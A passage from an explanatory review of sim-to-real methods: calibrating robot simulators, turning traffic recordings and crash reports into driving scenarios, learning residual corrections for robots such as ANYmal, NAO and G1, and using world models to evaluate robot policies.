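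DROPO's policies probably outperformed DROID's because DROPO found better central values for the physical settings. Tiboni and colleagues take the result as support for fitting a distribution, but DROPO's fitted distributions were so narrow that its policies trained on practically a single setting. The standard deviation for the mass of the box was about a tenth of a gram, around an average of 1.07 kilograms, and the other spreads were also tiny.

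### Settings that fit but are wrong

The two methods drew very different conclusions from the same recording of the box. The table gives averages over three fits.

| Setting | DROPO | DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1.07 kg | 0.83 kg |
| Sideways friction | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Forward friction | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Centre of mass, sideways | 1.2 cm | −2.8 cm |
| Centre of mass, forward | −3.2 cm | −2.8 cm |

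The estimates don't even agree on which side of the middle the weight lies. DROPO's last value is at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, which often means that the program would have gone further with a wider range. One 13-second push was probably not enough to separate the effects of five settings.

Fitted settings can also make up for errors elsewhere in the simulator, as the false friction coefficient did for the missing delay in the braking example. Tiboni and colleagues showed this with a simulated one-legged robot. They made its torso a kilogram too light and let the program adjust only the other three masses, whose true values were 3.9, 2.7 and 5.1 kilograms. DROPO returned averages of 4.7, 3.2 and 4.4 kilograms with wide spreads, although the recorded robot's masses never changed. With the correct torso mass, the spreads had shrunk almost to zero, so a wide spread can be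 a sign that something else in the simulator is wrong. Policies trained with these wrong masses still did almost as well on the original robot as a policy trained directly on it, while policies trained with DROID's single values did much worse.

Such compensation doesn't always work. Sobanbabu and colleagues compared several rules for the Go2's motors, which deliver less torque than commanded when the command is large. One rule multiplied every command by a fixed fraction. It made the error in real forward jumps 1.30 times as large as with ideal motors, and the error in turning jumps 1.54 times. A better rule used a curve that flattens out:

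τ_motor = κ tanh(τ_command / κ)

If κ is 30 N·m, a command of 10 N·m gives 9.6 N·m and a command of 40 N·m gives only 26 N·m. Scaling every command by the fraction that is right for 40 N·m would reduce 10 N·m to 6.5 N·m, making the simulated robot much too weak in gentle movements. With a separate κ for each type of motor, the errors fell to 0.55 and 0.76 of those with ideal motors. With one κ for all motors, the error for the turning jump was still 1.17 times that with ideal motors.

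*PaletteSim* (2026) also suggests that fitting physical settings alone may not be enough. PaletteSim is a neural network that imitates several physics engines, with an extra setting that changes its style of simulation. Fitting this setting along with the physical ones reduced the prediction error by a further 20.4 percent for a real G1 humanoid and 8.1 percent for a tossed box.

Even correct settings go out of date as the real system changes. In the shuffleboard test, each shot pushed some of the wax aside and changed the board's friction, so ASID had to estimate it again. Robots change more slowly, as their parts wear. An engineer can check for such changes by occasionally repeating a standard motion and comparing it with the simulator's prediction.

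### Will the fit hold for a new policy?

A policy trained in the calibrated simulator will probably move in ways that the recordings don't include. The three blocks in the earlier table behave identically under a push of 10 N, so a simulator with the wrong pair of values would pass every test at that force. If the policy learned to push with 20 N, the simulated acceleration could be wrong by 5 m/s².

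Shin and colleagues showed the same effect with a simple simulated system with two unknown settings. They calibrated it once on a recording of a sustained push and once on one that alternated between strong and weak pushes. Both fits matched their own recordings almost as closely as the noise allowed. But the sustained push gave the wrong settings, which predicted a new recording much less accurately than the settings from the alternating pushes did.

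The recordings need to resemble the movements the policy will make. PaletteSim was fitted to the first 1.6 seconds of each humanoid clip and tested on the next half second. This is a fairly easy test because the robot is usually still making the same movement. Bjelonic and colleagues recommend recordings that cover frequencies up to at least twice the highest one the walking policy is likely to use. For a robot whose legs swing about once a second, that means testing the joints at up to 2 Hz.

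Accurate predictions don't guarantee better control either. Shin and colleagues improved their predictions but report only limited improvements in control on the real K1. They suspect they couldn't determine enough of the settings from the robot's own sensors, since they had no outside cameras to track its body and had left out its mass distribution.

SimOpt deals with new motions most directly, because every update uses recordings of the latest policy. This requires running a half-trained policy on the real robot, where someone must supervise it and a bad guess about friction or mass can damage the machine. DROPO avoids that risk by using only existing recordings, but if the new policy moves differently, those recordings won't show that the settings are wrong.

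## How are recordings of real traffic turned into simulator configurations?

A simulated driving test needs a road, other vehicles and rules for how those vehicles behave, as well as correct physical constants. Developers often take all of this from real traffic, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call real-to-sim. Recordings are good evidence of where vehicles were and how fast they moved, but much weaker evidence of why the drivers acted as they did.

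### What a configuration contains

A simulator configuration for one driving test has five main parts:

- *Map*: lanes, junctions, signs and traffic lights.
- *Actors*: the other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
- *Start states*: each actor's position, direction and speed at time zero.
- *Triggers*: conditions that start an action, such as "the van changes lanes when the test car is 20 metres behind it".
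- *Driver parameters*: the numbers in the rules that move the traffic, such as the headway in IDM.

Engineers usually store the roads in the OpenDRIVE format, and the actors and events in OpenSCENARIO. Scripts written in Scenic, a programming language for driving scenes, can also specify ranges and probabilities, so one script can produce thousands of variants.

*Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that describes scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario describes events in words, such as "a van cuts in". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a gap of 10 to 30 metres, and a concrete scenario gives exact values, such as a gap of 18 metres. A single recording supplies one concrete scenario, so an engineer who wants variants has to get the ranges from another source.

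Getting from a recording to a running test usually takes five steps:

1. Software detects each road user in every camera or laser frame and links the detections into tracks.
2. It matches the tracks to lanes on a map and picks out events such as lane changes and hard braking.
3. A program writes the map, start states and events into a scenario file.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the file follows the format and that every vehicle starts on a road.
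5. The simulator runs the file, and engineers compare the result with the recording.

Errors in the first step carry into the later steps. Suppose a camera takes 25 frames a second and each measured position can be wrong by 10 centimetres. If two successive errors point in opposite directions, a car can appear to move 20 centimetres too far in 0.04 seconds, so its measured speed is wrong by 5 m/s. Averaging over a second reduces the error to 0.2 m/s but hides sudden actions. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second will appear to brake at only 3 m/s².

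### Fitting one driver's headway

Suppose a car is following another in steady traffic at 10 m/s, and the tracks show a gap of 22 metres. Neither car is accelerating and the gap isn't changing, so the IDM formula reduces to

s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

With a desired speed v₀ of 15 m/s, the square root is 0.896. With a minimum gap s₀ of 2 metres, the headway is

T = (22 × 0.896 − 2) / 10 ≈ 1.8 seconds

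The headway inferred from a gap depends on the driver's desired speed, which the engineer can't observe while the car is stuck behind another. The same gap would imply a headway of 1.4 seconds if the driver wanted to go at 12 m/s, and 1.9 seconds at 20 m/s. A recording of the same driver on an empty road would show the desired speed, but most cameras film each car too briefly to capture it both on an empty road and behind another car.

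### Why the average driver is misleading

Suppose that half the drivers on this road leave 11 metres and the other half leave 33. The average gap is still 22 metres, and the fitted headways of about 0.8 and 2.8 seconds still average 1.8. A simulator that gives every driver a headway of 1.8 seconds therefore has the right average gap and the right number of cars passing per hour.

Simulating every driver as the average driver makes a lane-change test too easy for some vehicles and too hard for others. A car that needs a gap of 15 metres can enter every gap in the simulation but only half of the real ones, while a lorry that needs 25 metres can enter none of the simulated gaps but half of the real ones.

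The simulator also gets emergency stops wrong. If every driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and all cars brake equally hard, each following car travels 15 metres further than the car in front before stopping. Nobody crashes when every gap is 22 metres, but in the real mixture every driver who left 11 metres crashes.

Engineers therefore need to fit the spread of headways as well as the average. They can estimate the parameters separately for each recorded driver, then give each simulated driver one of those complete sets. Drawing each parameter independently could produce combinations that no real driver has, such as close following with a low desired speed if the drivers who follow closely all want to go fast. Engineers also have to separate differences between drivers from changes in one driver's behaviour, because a driver who leaves 11 metres now may leave 20 a minute later.

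A distribution that describes uncertainty about the average driver can't represent the differences between real drivers, because it narrows as more data comes in and those differences don't shrink.

### Calibrating traffic from counts

Few roads have cameras that track every car, so engineers often calibrate simulators against counts from roadside sensors. Many use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Harth, Langer and Bogenberger used traffic counts and traffic-light records from the German city of Ingolstadt to calibrate a SUMO model for testing automated driving. *Calibration of Vehicular Traffic Simulation Models by Local Optimization* (2025) describes a method that divides a city into regions and calibrates the traffic locally, using only counts.

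*Hyperlocal urban NO2 hotspot modeling driven by microscopic traffic data* (2026), an air-pollution study in Leipzig, describes a traffic model that starts from an existing estimate of who travels where. Researchers refined the estimate with a city map of traffic volumes, and the simulation then adjusts to speeds and flows from fixed sensors. Because the network is large, SUMO runs in a simplified mode that still represents individual vehicles. This mode may be accurate enough to estimate exhaust fumes on a street, but a test of how a car merges needs realistic gaps between vehicles.

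Vehicle counts alone don't determine the speed or spacing of traffic. If cars are 4.5 metres long, traffic at 10 m/s with 22-metre gaps carries about 1,360 cars an hour, the same as traffic at 30 m/s with 75-metre gaps. A program that fits only the counts could therefore reproduce a slow, dense queue as fast, open traffic.

*The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) compared calibration methods on a simulated motorway slip road 1.3 kilometres long, with 400 vehicles over eight minutes. The "real" data came from another simulation, so an exact match was possible in principle. The genetic algorithm and SPSA both fitted the simulator to counts. SPSA changes all the settings slightly at random and keeps moving in the direction that reduces the error. The table gives average errors, and lower is better.

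| Method | Error in counts | Error in headway distribution | Error in speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO's default settings | 5.1 | 30.7 | 39.8% |
| Bayesian fit of IDM to vehicle tracks | 5.9 | 27.8 | 32.9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.4 | 23.4 | 9.6% |
| SPSA | 3.6 | 23.5 | 18.1% |
| Simulation-in-the-loop search | 3.7 | 18.1 | 5.2% |

SPSA and the simulation-in-the-loop search matched the counts about equally well, but SPSA's error in speeds was more than three times as large. A developer who checked only the counts would have missed this difference.

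As in the braking example, one error can hide another. Hickert and colleagues point out that overly aggressive simulated drivers might partly compensate for the wrong number of cars.

Hickert and colleagues argue that the automation of these methods is an illusion, because published results depend on a lot of unreported manual work, such as choosing the permitted range of each setting or how long to let traffic build up before measuring. They cite an estimate that collecting data, building a model and calibrating it takes between 180 and 4,500 working hours for a single stretch of motorway. When they ran the methods without such tuning on larger networks, including about four miles of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, the results were not accurate enough to recreate the stop-and-go waves in the recorded traffic.

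### Rebuilding crashes from police reports

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few crashes, so some researchers start from crash reports instead. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) converted US reports of fatal crashes into CARLA scenarios. The reports give the location, the type of crash, the vehicles' speeds and the point of impact on each vehicle, but not where the vehicles were in the seconds before the crash.

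TRACE gets the roads from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and gives a language model the crash report and the nearby road layout. The model works backwards from the reported speeds, angles and events to estimate where each vehicle started. A program checks that these positions are on the road and that the vehicles face the right way. If either check fails, the program sends the error back to the model, which makes a new estimate. The simulator then drives both vehicles to the crash site.

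A reconstruction counts as successful if it meets three conditions:

- The vehicles collide within 5 metres of the reported location.
- The point of impact on each vehicle is within two hours of the reported one on a clock face, where 12 is the front.
- Each vehicle turns left, turns right or goes straight, as reported.

Of 100 randomly chosen reports, 52 passed. Salsabil and Elbaum dropped 17 because their map converter can't handle bridges and tunnels, 10 because information was missing and 8 because the reported location was inconsistent. Another 13 produced a map but no collision.

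The checks are fairly loose. Five of the twelve clock positions count as a match for each vehicle, and the program steers both vehicles to the reported location, so a collision there is weak evidence that the simulated approach was right. Many starting positions and last-second manoeuvres could cause the same damage. The 52 scenarios also aren't typical of crashes. All involve two vehicles, and 42 are head-on or angled collisions, while only 3 are rear-end.

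Other projects also generate variants of the crashes described in the reports. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that turns reports into Scenic scripts. Its developers compared the simulated scenes with police sketches and generated 2,000 random variants of each scenario that kept the crash's core geometry. The variants may compensate for uncertainty about the starting positions if the true positions fall within the chosen ranges.

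### Language models as writers of configurations

A language model can produce a valid simulator configuration that describes the wrong event. *Generating Traffic Scenarios via In-Context Learning to Learn Better Motion Planner* (Aiersilan, 2024) uses a language model to turn written descriptions into CARLA configurations. A program then checks every term against the simulator's documentation. CARLA has no setting for a storm, so the program replaces "storm" with "rain". If it finds no synonym for an unsupported term, it deletes the term. The resulting file runs without errors, but it may omit the strong wind that made the original situation dangerous.

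Behaviour also has to fit the scenario file format. *Txt2Sce* (2025) describes a system that reads Californian reports of crashes involving self-driving cars and breaks the other road users' behaviour into sequences of 13 kinds of action, such as turning and slowing down. A language model writes only parts of the OpenSCENARIO file, and a fixed template supplies the rest, which leaves fewer places for the model to make formatting mistakes. But the action "slows down" doesn't record whether the driver is giving way, looking for a parking space or falling asleep, which would affect what the driver does next.

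### TrafficAlign: scenarios from driving videos

In *TrafficAlign*, Tu, Niu and Zhang (June 2026) described a system that learns what traffic is like in a region and generates new scenarios to match. They collected 261 videos filmed from moving cars in Los Angeles, New York City, Yellowstone, Yosemite, small towns in Pennsylvania, and Switzerland, and took one frame every 15 seconds.

GPT-4.1 nano describes each frame in words, including the weather, the lanes, and the position, behaviour and speed of every road user. GPT-5 then translates the description into a structured format, and a program checks that the essential fields are filled in and sends incomplete descriptions back to be rewritten. The program also discards frames that don't show traffic, such as title screens. Tu and colleagues used the accepted descriptions to train a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which writes new scenarios.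 A rule-based program converts these into Scenic scripts for CARLA.

The model practically has to invent details in the first step. A still image can't show how fast a car is moving, but the instructions require a speed in whole kilometres per hour and suggest 30 to 50 for ordinary city traffic. They also tell the model to write "is" instead of "appears", so guesses look the same as measurements in the data.

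Tu and colleagues checked 120 of the translations by hand and found invented details in 13, most often a wrong number of lanes. They compared the structured version with the written description, so they would not have caught anything the first model had misread in the image. The program's test for missing fields can't catch contradictions, such as "clear weather beneath an overcast sky" in one of the published descriptions.

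Tu and colleagues tested the scenarios on three driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each method supplied 40 starting scenarios, and a search kept the two most difficult variants of each one. The baselines included ChatScene, which asks a language model for dangerous scenarios, and general-purpose models that were simply asked for scenarios in Los Angeles.

| Source of scenarios | Collision rate |
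|---|---|
| TrafficAlign, Los Angeles | 93.3% |
| TrafficAlign, small towns | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Los Angeles | 89.4% |
| GPT-5, Los Angeles | 88.9% |
| ChatScene | 82.5% |
| CARLA Scenario Generator (hand-written rules) | 67.6% |

These rates measure difficulty, and a scenario can be difficult without being realistic. The policies were also weak. Each received only its speed, its rate of turning, the distance to the next point on its route and a signal for vehicles in front, so it could not detect a pedestrian stepping out from the side.

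Further training on Yosemite scenarios cut the policies' average collision rate from 96.5 to 60.4 percent on a test set of unused scenarios from both methods, compared with 64.1 percent after training on ChatScene's. Both results are the best of ten checks during training, so they probably make the policies look slightly better than they are. Nobody tested the policies outside CARLA.

The evidence that the scenarios are realistic is weaker. When Tu and colleagues plotted scenarios from TrafficAlign and the general-purpose models by how similar their wording was, only TrafficAlign's overlapped with real scenes. But the descriptions of the real scenes came from the same process that had produced TrafficAlign's training data, so some of the overlap may reflect a shared writing style. Six graduate students also rated how likely 100 TrafficAlign scenarios were to occur in the stated place. Their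 ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 for New York and 4.63 for Yellowstone, but they did not rate the other models' scenarios for comparison.

The scenarios did pick up some obvious regional differences. New York's had more pedestrians crossing and more parked cars, and Yellowstone's had bison.

### REARL: correcting traffic while it runs

A configuration can start out realistic but drift away from real traffic as the simulated drivers react to one another. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (*REARL*, September 2026) tried to correct this drift during the run. They cut HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, into 741 one-minute scenes with at least ten vehicles each. They then grouped similar scenes into 15 clusters and used the scene at the centre of each cluster as a reference.

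While the simulation runs, a program finds the reference scene with the most similar spacing and makes two comparisons. One is the average distance between vehicles. The other is the Hellinger distance between the speeds in the last five seconds and those in the reference:

H = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of simulated and real speeds in band i. H is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If either difference exceeds a threshold, a language model chooses actions for the background vehicles, such as changing lanes, using the real speeds and spacings as a guide. If its answer isn't a permitted action, the vehicle goes back to its ordinary rules.

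Bi and colleagues tested REARL on 50 other HighD scenes, with ten vehicles on a four-lane road. One baseline used IDM with a standard lane-changing rule, and another used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A third baseline, CRITICAL, uses a language model to adjust only the starting configuration.

| Method | Speed difference (H) | Spacing error | Average headway | Lane changes per car per second |
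|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.346 | 90% | 7.7 s | 0.008 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.326 | 139% | 10.7 s | 0.014 |
| CRITICAL | 0.328 | 205% | 7.2 s | 0.563 |
| REARL with Qwen3 | 0.307 | 84% | 22.9 s | 0.071 |
| REARL with DeepSeek-R1 | 0.256 | 86% | 16.3 s | 0.062 |
| REARL with GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.313 | 121% | 14.2 s | 0.062 |

All three versions of REARL matched the real speeds better than the baselines did. The improvement in spacing is doubtful. With Qwen3, the default model, the spacing error was only 6 percentage points lower than with the rules alone, and with GLM it was higher. In a separate test on 15 scenes, the spacing error varied between 82 and 135 percent as the thresholds changed, with no clear pattern.

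Speed and spacing are also the two things REARL monitors and corrects, so headways and lane changes test it more independently. Bi and colleagues give no real-traffic values for either, but REARL's look implausible. Its headway of 22.9 seconds at 25 m/s is a gap of about 570 metres. Its rate of 0.071 lane changes per second means each car changes lanes about four times a minute, compared with once every two minutes under the rules. Bi and colleagues describe the long headways as conservative and the lane-change rate as moderate, but caution that neither result proves the traffic is safe or realistic.

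REARL is also slow. In a timing test over ten decision steps, it averaged 86 seconds, compared with less than half a millisecond for the rules.

### What happens when the tested car acts differently?

Suppose a recording shows a van moving into the lane four seconds after the start, when the car that made the recording is 20 metres behind. The scenario file could make the van change lanes after four seconds, or when the test car is 20 metres behind. Both versions reproduce the recording exactly.

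An engineer then tests a planner that slows down earlier and is 35 metres behind after four seconds. In the first version, the van moves over with plenty of room. In the second, it waits until the test car has closed to 20 metres, so the careful planner faces the same tight cut-in. A real van driver might have taken the larger gap sooner, or might have moved over at four seconds regardless if a slow lorry was blocking the way. The recording is consistent with all of these explanations, and the file stores a trigger but no reason for it.

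Reconstructed crashes have the same problem. Suppose a driving system takes over one of the cars and reaches the junction a second later than the original driver did. The other car, following its stored path at 15 m/s, will already be 15 metres past the crash site, so the system avoids the collision without having detected the danger.

Recordings of many cars at the same junction would help, because some would have left larger gaps than others. An engineer could then estimate how the chance that a van pulls out depends on the size of the gap. This estimate could still be misleading if drivers leave large gaps mainly when traffic is light, since vans then have less reason to change lanes. A more direct test would be to drive a car through the junction many times, choosing the gap at random each time.

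Rare events need a different remedy because recordings often miss them. If a type of event happens once in 1,000 hours of driving on average, 100 hours of recordings have about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Sampling can also miss recorded events. TrafficAlign samples one frame every 15 seconds, so it has about a 13 percent chance of catching an event that lasts two seconds. Crash reports can supply some of the missing events, but they don't show how often drivers got into the same situation and avoided a crash.

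## What can be done when no setting of the rules fits?

Calibration can't fix a simulator whose rules leave out the cause of the error, and an engineer can't always write the missing rule. Researchers can instead train a neural network on real recordings to make up for what the rules get wrong. The network may correct an ordinary simulator, add details that a very simple simulator omits, or replace the rules entirely. Learned corrections have improved results on several real robots. Fully learned simulators have had some success since early 2026, but they still make serious errors in simulating contact.

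### Correcting the state or the action

A residual model is a learned correction to a rule-based simulator. If f is the simulator's rule and g is the trained network, the correction can go in either of two places:

state correction: s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t)

action correction: s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t + g(s_t, a_t))

Suppose a policy commands 40 N·m from a knee motor that delivers only 26 N·m on the real robot. With a state correction, the simulator computes the motion for 40 N·m, and the network then moves the leg back to where 26 N·m would have put it. With an action correction, the network subtracts 14 N·m from the command before the simulator computes the motion.

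A bad action correction makes the leg too weak or too strong, but the simulator's rules still keep the foot above the floor, whereas a bad state correction can push the foot through the floor. But an action correction can't reproduce every error. While a robot is in the air, no joint torque changes the path of its centre of mass, so no correction to the joint commands can imitate a gust of wind.

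### A learned motor for ANYmal

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced only the rule for the motors with a small neural network, which they trained to predict each joint's torque. They kept the ordinary rules for the robot's body and its contacts. The rigid links of the robot, a four-legged machine called ANYmal, behave much as textbook physics predicts, but its motors are harder to describe because each one drives its joint through a spring and receives commands through several layers of software.

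The network receives the joint's speed and the difference between its commanded and actual angles, both at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. It needs the past values because nobody can measure the motor's internal state directly. To collect data, the team made the robot's feet trace waves at 1 to 25 cycles a second and disturbed the robot by hand. With 12 joints and 400 readings a second, they collected more than a million samples in less than four minutes.

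| Motor model | Torque error on similar motions | Torque error on trained policies' motions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal motor | 3.55 N·m | 5.74 N·m |
| Learned motor | 0.74 N·m | 0.97 N·m |

The learned model's error rose by 31 percent when trained policies moved the robot in new ways. The ideal motor model's error rose even more, so the new motions were probably harder to predict in general.

Policies trained with ideal motors couldn't take a single step on the real robot without falling, and neither could policies trained with a detailed hand-written motor model that the team had tuned for more than a week. The training was otherwise identical to that with the learned motor model, so the motor models caused the falls. With the learned model, ANYmal ran at 1.5 m/s, up from its previous record of 1.2 m/s, and got up from all nine fallen positions the team tried. The policies kept working for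 more than three months, even after the team fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

This method requires torque measurements, which many robots can't provide. It also assumes the motors are independent, which Hwangbo and colleagues warn may not be true of hydraulic joints that share a pressure supply.

### Grounded action transformation

Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, learned an action correction without measuring torque. They trained two networks. The first, f_real, predicts the joint positions that the real robot would reach after a command. The second, f_sim⁻¹, works backwards to find the command that would take the simulated robot to those positions. Together they convert the policy's command a into a new one:

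â = f_sim⁻¹(s, f_real(s, a))

Suppose the policy commands a knee to bend by 10 degrees, but the real knee would bend by only 8. The first network predicts 8 degrees, and the second finds the command, perhaps 8.5 degrees, that makes the simulated knee bend by 8.

Hanna and Stone recorded 15 walks by a NAO, a small humanoid robot, in about five minutes and used them to correct a simulator. A search algorithm then improved the walk over 30,000 simulated runs. The researchers tested the best walk from each of ten rounds of the search five times on the robot and rejected any that made it fall, so the corrected simulator only had to produce some good candidates. The fastest stable walk reached 26.3 cm/s with one simulator and 26.9 cm/s with another, compared with 19.5 cm/s for the original hand-written walk. Repeating the whole process once more with the first simulator raised the gain over the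 hand-written walk to 43 percent.

Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020) report in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* that grounded action transformation is not robust when the policy is a neural network, and they train the correction by reinforcement learning instead. The original method also predicts a single outcome for each command, but a foot on rough ground may slip on one step and hold on the next. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) extends the method to random outcomes. According to the project's *SGAT poster*, a NAO robot trained this way learned to walk over uneven ground, although the simulated ground was flat.

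### ASAP: corrections for a jumping humanoid

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, applied an action correction to the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall, in four steps:

1. They trained policies in simulation to copy movements from videos of people, then ran them on the robot and recorded the results.
2. They put the simulated robot in each recorded state and trained a network to adjust the recorded command so that the simulated robot reached the recorded next state. The reward also penalised large adjustments.
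3. They fixed this network in place and trained the policies further in the corrected simulator.
4. They ran the new policies on the robot without the network, since the real joints already produce the errors that the network imitates.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, skipping the further training and subtracting the correction from the policy's commands gave larger errors than making no correction.

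They first compared methods without a physical robot, using a second simulator in place of the real world. The table shows the average position error of the robot's body parts when they replayed commands from that simulator in the training simulator.

| Method | Replays of 0.25 s | Replays of 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.5 mm | 80.8 mm |
| Fitted physical settings | 19.4 mm | 77.6 mm |
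| Learned state correction | 24.4 mm | 68.1 mm |
| Learned action correction | 19.9 mm | 37.9 mm |

The action correction made no difference at first but halved the error over a full second. The state correction fitted its training data too closely, and its small errors built up. It matched the robot's pose slightly better when the researchers ignored the robot's position in the room. Policies trained with the state correction succeeded 66.7 percent of the time on the hardest movements, compared with 100 percent for the other methods. The poor result for fitted settings is weak evidence against calibration in general, because the search tried only a limited set of values for a few kinds of setting.

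Correcting all 23 of the G1's joints would have taken more than 400 real recordings. The violent movements overheated the motors and broke two robots, so the team used 100 recordings to correct only the four joints in the ankles, which contain a linkage that is hard to model. On the real robot, the average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a celebration move that was not in the correction's training data. The second result is encouraging, but the hardware comparison covered only two movements and did not include a calibrated simulator.

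### Why an abstract simulator needs a memory

A residual model usually assumes that the simulator and the robot have the same state variables. Deng and colleagues studied the case where the simulator deliberately leaves most of them out. Their simulator describes a NAO robot with only four variables, for its position and velocity, while the robot's fuller state has 30, including its joint angles.

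Suppose that, from the same position and velocity and after the same command, a steady NAO moves 10 centimetres but one that has just changed direction moves only 5. If the two cases are equally common in the recordings, the best prediction from those four numbers is 7.5 centimetres, which is wrong for both. In symbols, the real robot has

P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i) ≠ P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, s_{i−1}, a_{i−1})

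where s is the simplified state. The previous state and command add information because they show whether the robot has just turned. The correction therefore needs the robot's history, and so does the policy, which should slow down when the robot is unsteady.

Their method, ASTRA (April 2026), uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary z of everything that has happened so far. For each recorded step, the researchers put the simple simulator in the matching simplified state and gave it the same command. The network learned from the difference between the simulated and real results, with three training losses:

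- *State*: the squared error in the corrected next position and velocity.
- *Reward*: the squared error in predicting the reward the real robot received.
- *Next summary*: −log N(z_{i+1} | μ, σ²), which is small when the network's predicted mean μ and variance σ² fit the summary that actually came next.

The first loss alone would let the network discard any information that doesn't help predict the next position, even if the task depends on it. The other two losses encourage it to keep information that matters for the reward and for later steps.

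The policy then trains in the corrected simulator, with the summary z as its input. After the point moves, the network shifts it to where a NAO robot would probably be, and the summary updates. To run the policy on the robot, the team trained a second network to turn the robot's full history into the same kind of summary.

Deng and colleagues tested ASTRA on two tasks with a real NAO robot: walking through a maze without touching the walls, and kicking a ball into a goal within 30 seconds. They recorded 200 runs for the ball task and 50 for the maze, which they expanded to 200 by rotating and shifting them. They averaged the results over three training runs with 20 trials each.

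| Method | Maze | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27% | 7% |
| Random changes to actions in training | 33% | 12% |
| COMPASS (random changes to friction, noise and timing) | 50% | 40% |
| RMA (estimates physical settings from recent movement) | 51% | 10% |
| Learning from recordings without a simulator | 17% | 5% |
| Uncorrected policy, further trained on recordings | 31% | 8% |
| NAS (correction with memory, state loss only) | 53% | 37% |
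| ASTRA | 73% | 56% |

ASTRA's lead in the maze is fairly convincing, since its three training runs gave similar results. Its lead with the ball is less certain because the results for COMPASS and NAS varied by more than 20 percentage points between training runs. Policies from the uncorrected simulator tended to cut corners, which is safe for a point that can turn instantly but not for a walking robot. ASTRA's successful routes were longer, averaging 12.3 metres compared with 10.9.

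In a simulated maze, the full method succeeded 40 percent of the time. Removing the next-summary loss reduced the success rate to 35 percent, and removing the reward loss reduced it to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent for NAS. Going from 150 to 300 recordings improved success by less than 10 percent.

History helps only if the missing detail has already affected it, so it can't help with a wet patch that the robot hasn't reached yet. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the simulator omits too much, and they don't know how to determine that limit in advance.

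### Replacing the rules altogether

A learned simulator, or world model, has no hand-written rule to correct. Zidan and colleagues describe it as a network that estimates

p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t)

which is the probability of the next state, observation and reward after an action. When the observations are incomplete, the state is again a summary of the history. In practice people use the term "world model" loosely. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) points out that it covers both physics engines and video models that draw beautiful but physically impossible flames.

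Some learned simulators are now good enough to rank robot policies. In *RoboWorld* (2026), eight policies controlled a robot inside a video model, and their ranking closely matched the real RoboArena leaderboard. The evaluation took 100 GPU-hours. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates for six policies over 90 sessions each, but its model only predicted the outcome of actions the policies had already chosen, which is easier than a closed-loop test. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores also agreed strongly with real results on four tasks, though they were slightly too high and every trial started from the kind of situation the model had trained on.

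Individual predictions are much less reliable. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a real robot failing to grasp a piece of fruit while a world model, given the same actions, generates a successful grasp. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) attributes such errors to training mostly on successful demonstrations, in which an object nearly always moves when a gripper closes around it. O'Shei also reports that Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the robot's arm but only 45.4 for the object it was handling. In *WorldLine* (2026), an AI model judging the best world model's videos reached the right verdict on success or failure in only 74 percent of cases, though some mistakes may have come from the judge rather than the videos.

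A model can make frequent mistakes and still rank policies correctly. Suppose it misjudges 26 percent of successes and 26 percent of failures. A policy that actually succeeds 80 percent of the time will appear to succeed 64 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 40 percent of the time will appear to succeed 45 percent. The better policy stays ahead, although the gap shrinks from 40 points to 19. The ranking is at risk when the mistakes favour one policy. For example, a model that mistakes near misses for successful grasps would overrate a policy that often just misses, compared with one that visibly drops objects.

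*PrimeSim* (2026) describes a case where a model's errors were larger for some policies than for others. The paper's own model ranked eight policies in the same order as a rule-based simulator, but a rival model underrated the three best by 12 to 18 percentage points. Errors on the best policies do the most harm because those are the ones developers mostly want to compare.

Some developers of driving simulators use learned models only for the camera images. A neural reconstruction uses recorded images of a street to draw it from new positions, but becomes less reliable as the test car moves away from the recorded route. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, which generates sensor images inside the driving simulator AlpaSim while other parts of the simulator handle physics and traffic. nuPlan with SMART agents does the reverse,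 using a learned model only for the traffic. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a small camera-only policy, trained in under a day, beat two of Nvidia's Alpamayo models in AlpaSim. This is useful evidence about the policies, but a result inside AlpaSim can't show whether its scores hold on a real road.

### Training inside a learned simulator

World models have also helped train policies that work on real robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 percent. The best competing policy reached 61.4 percent.

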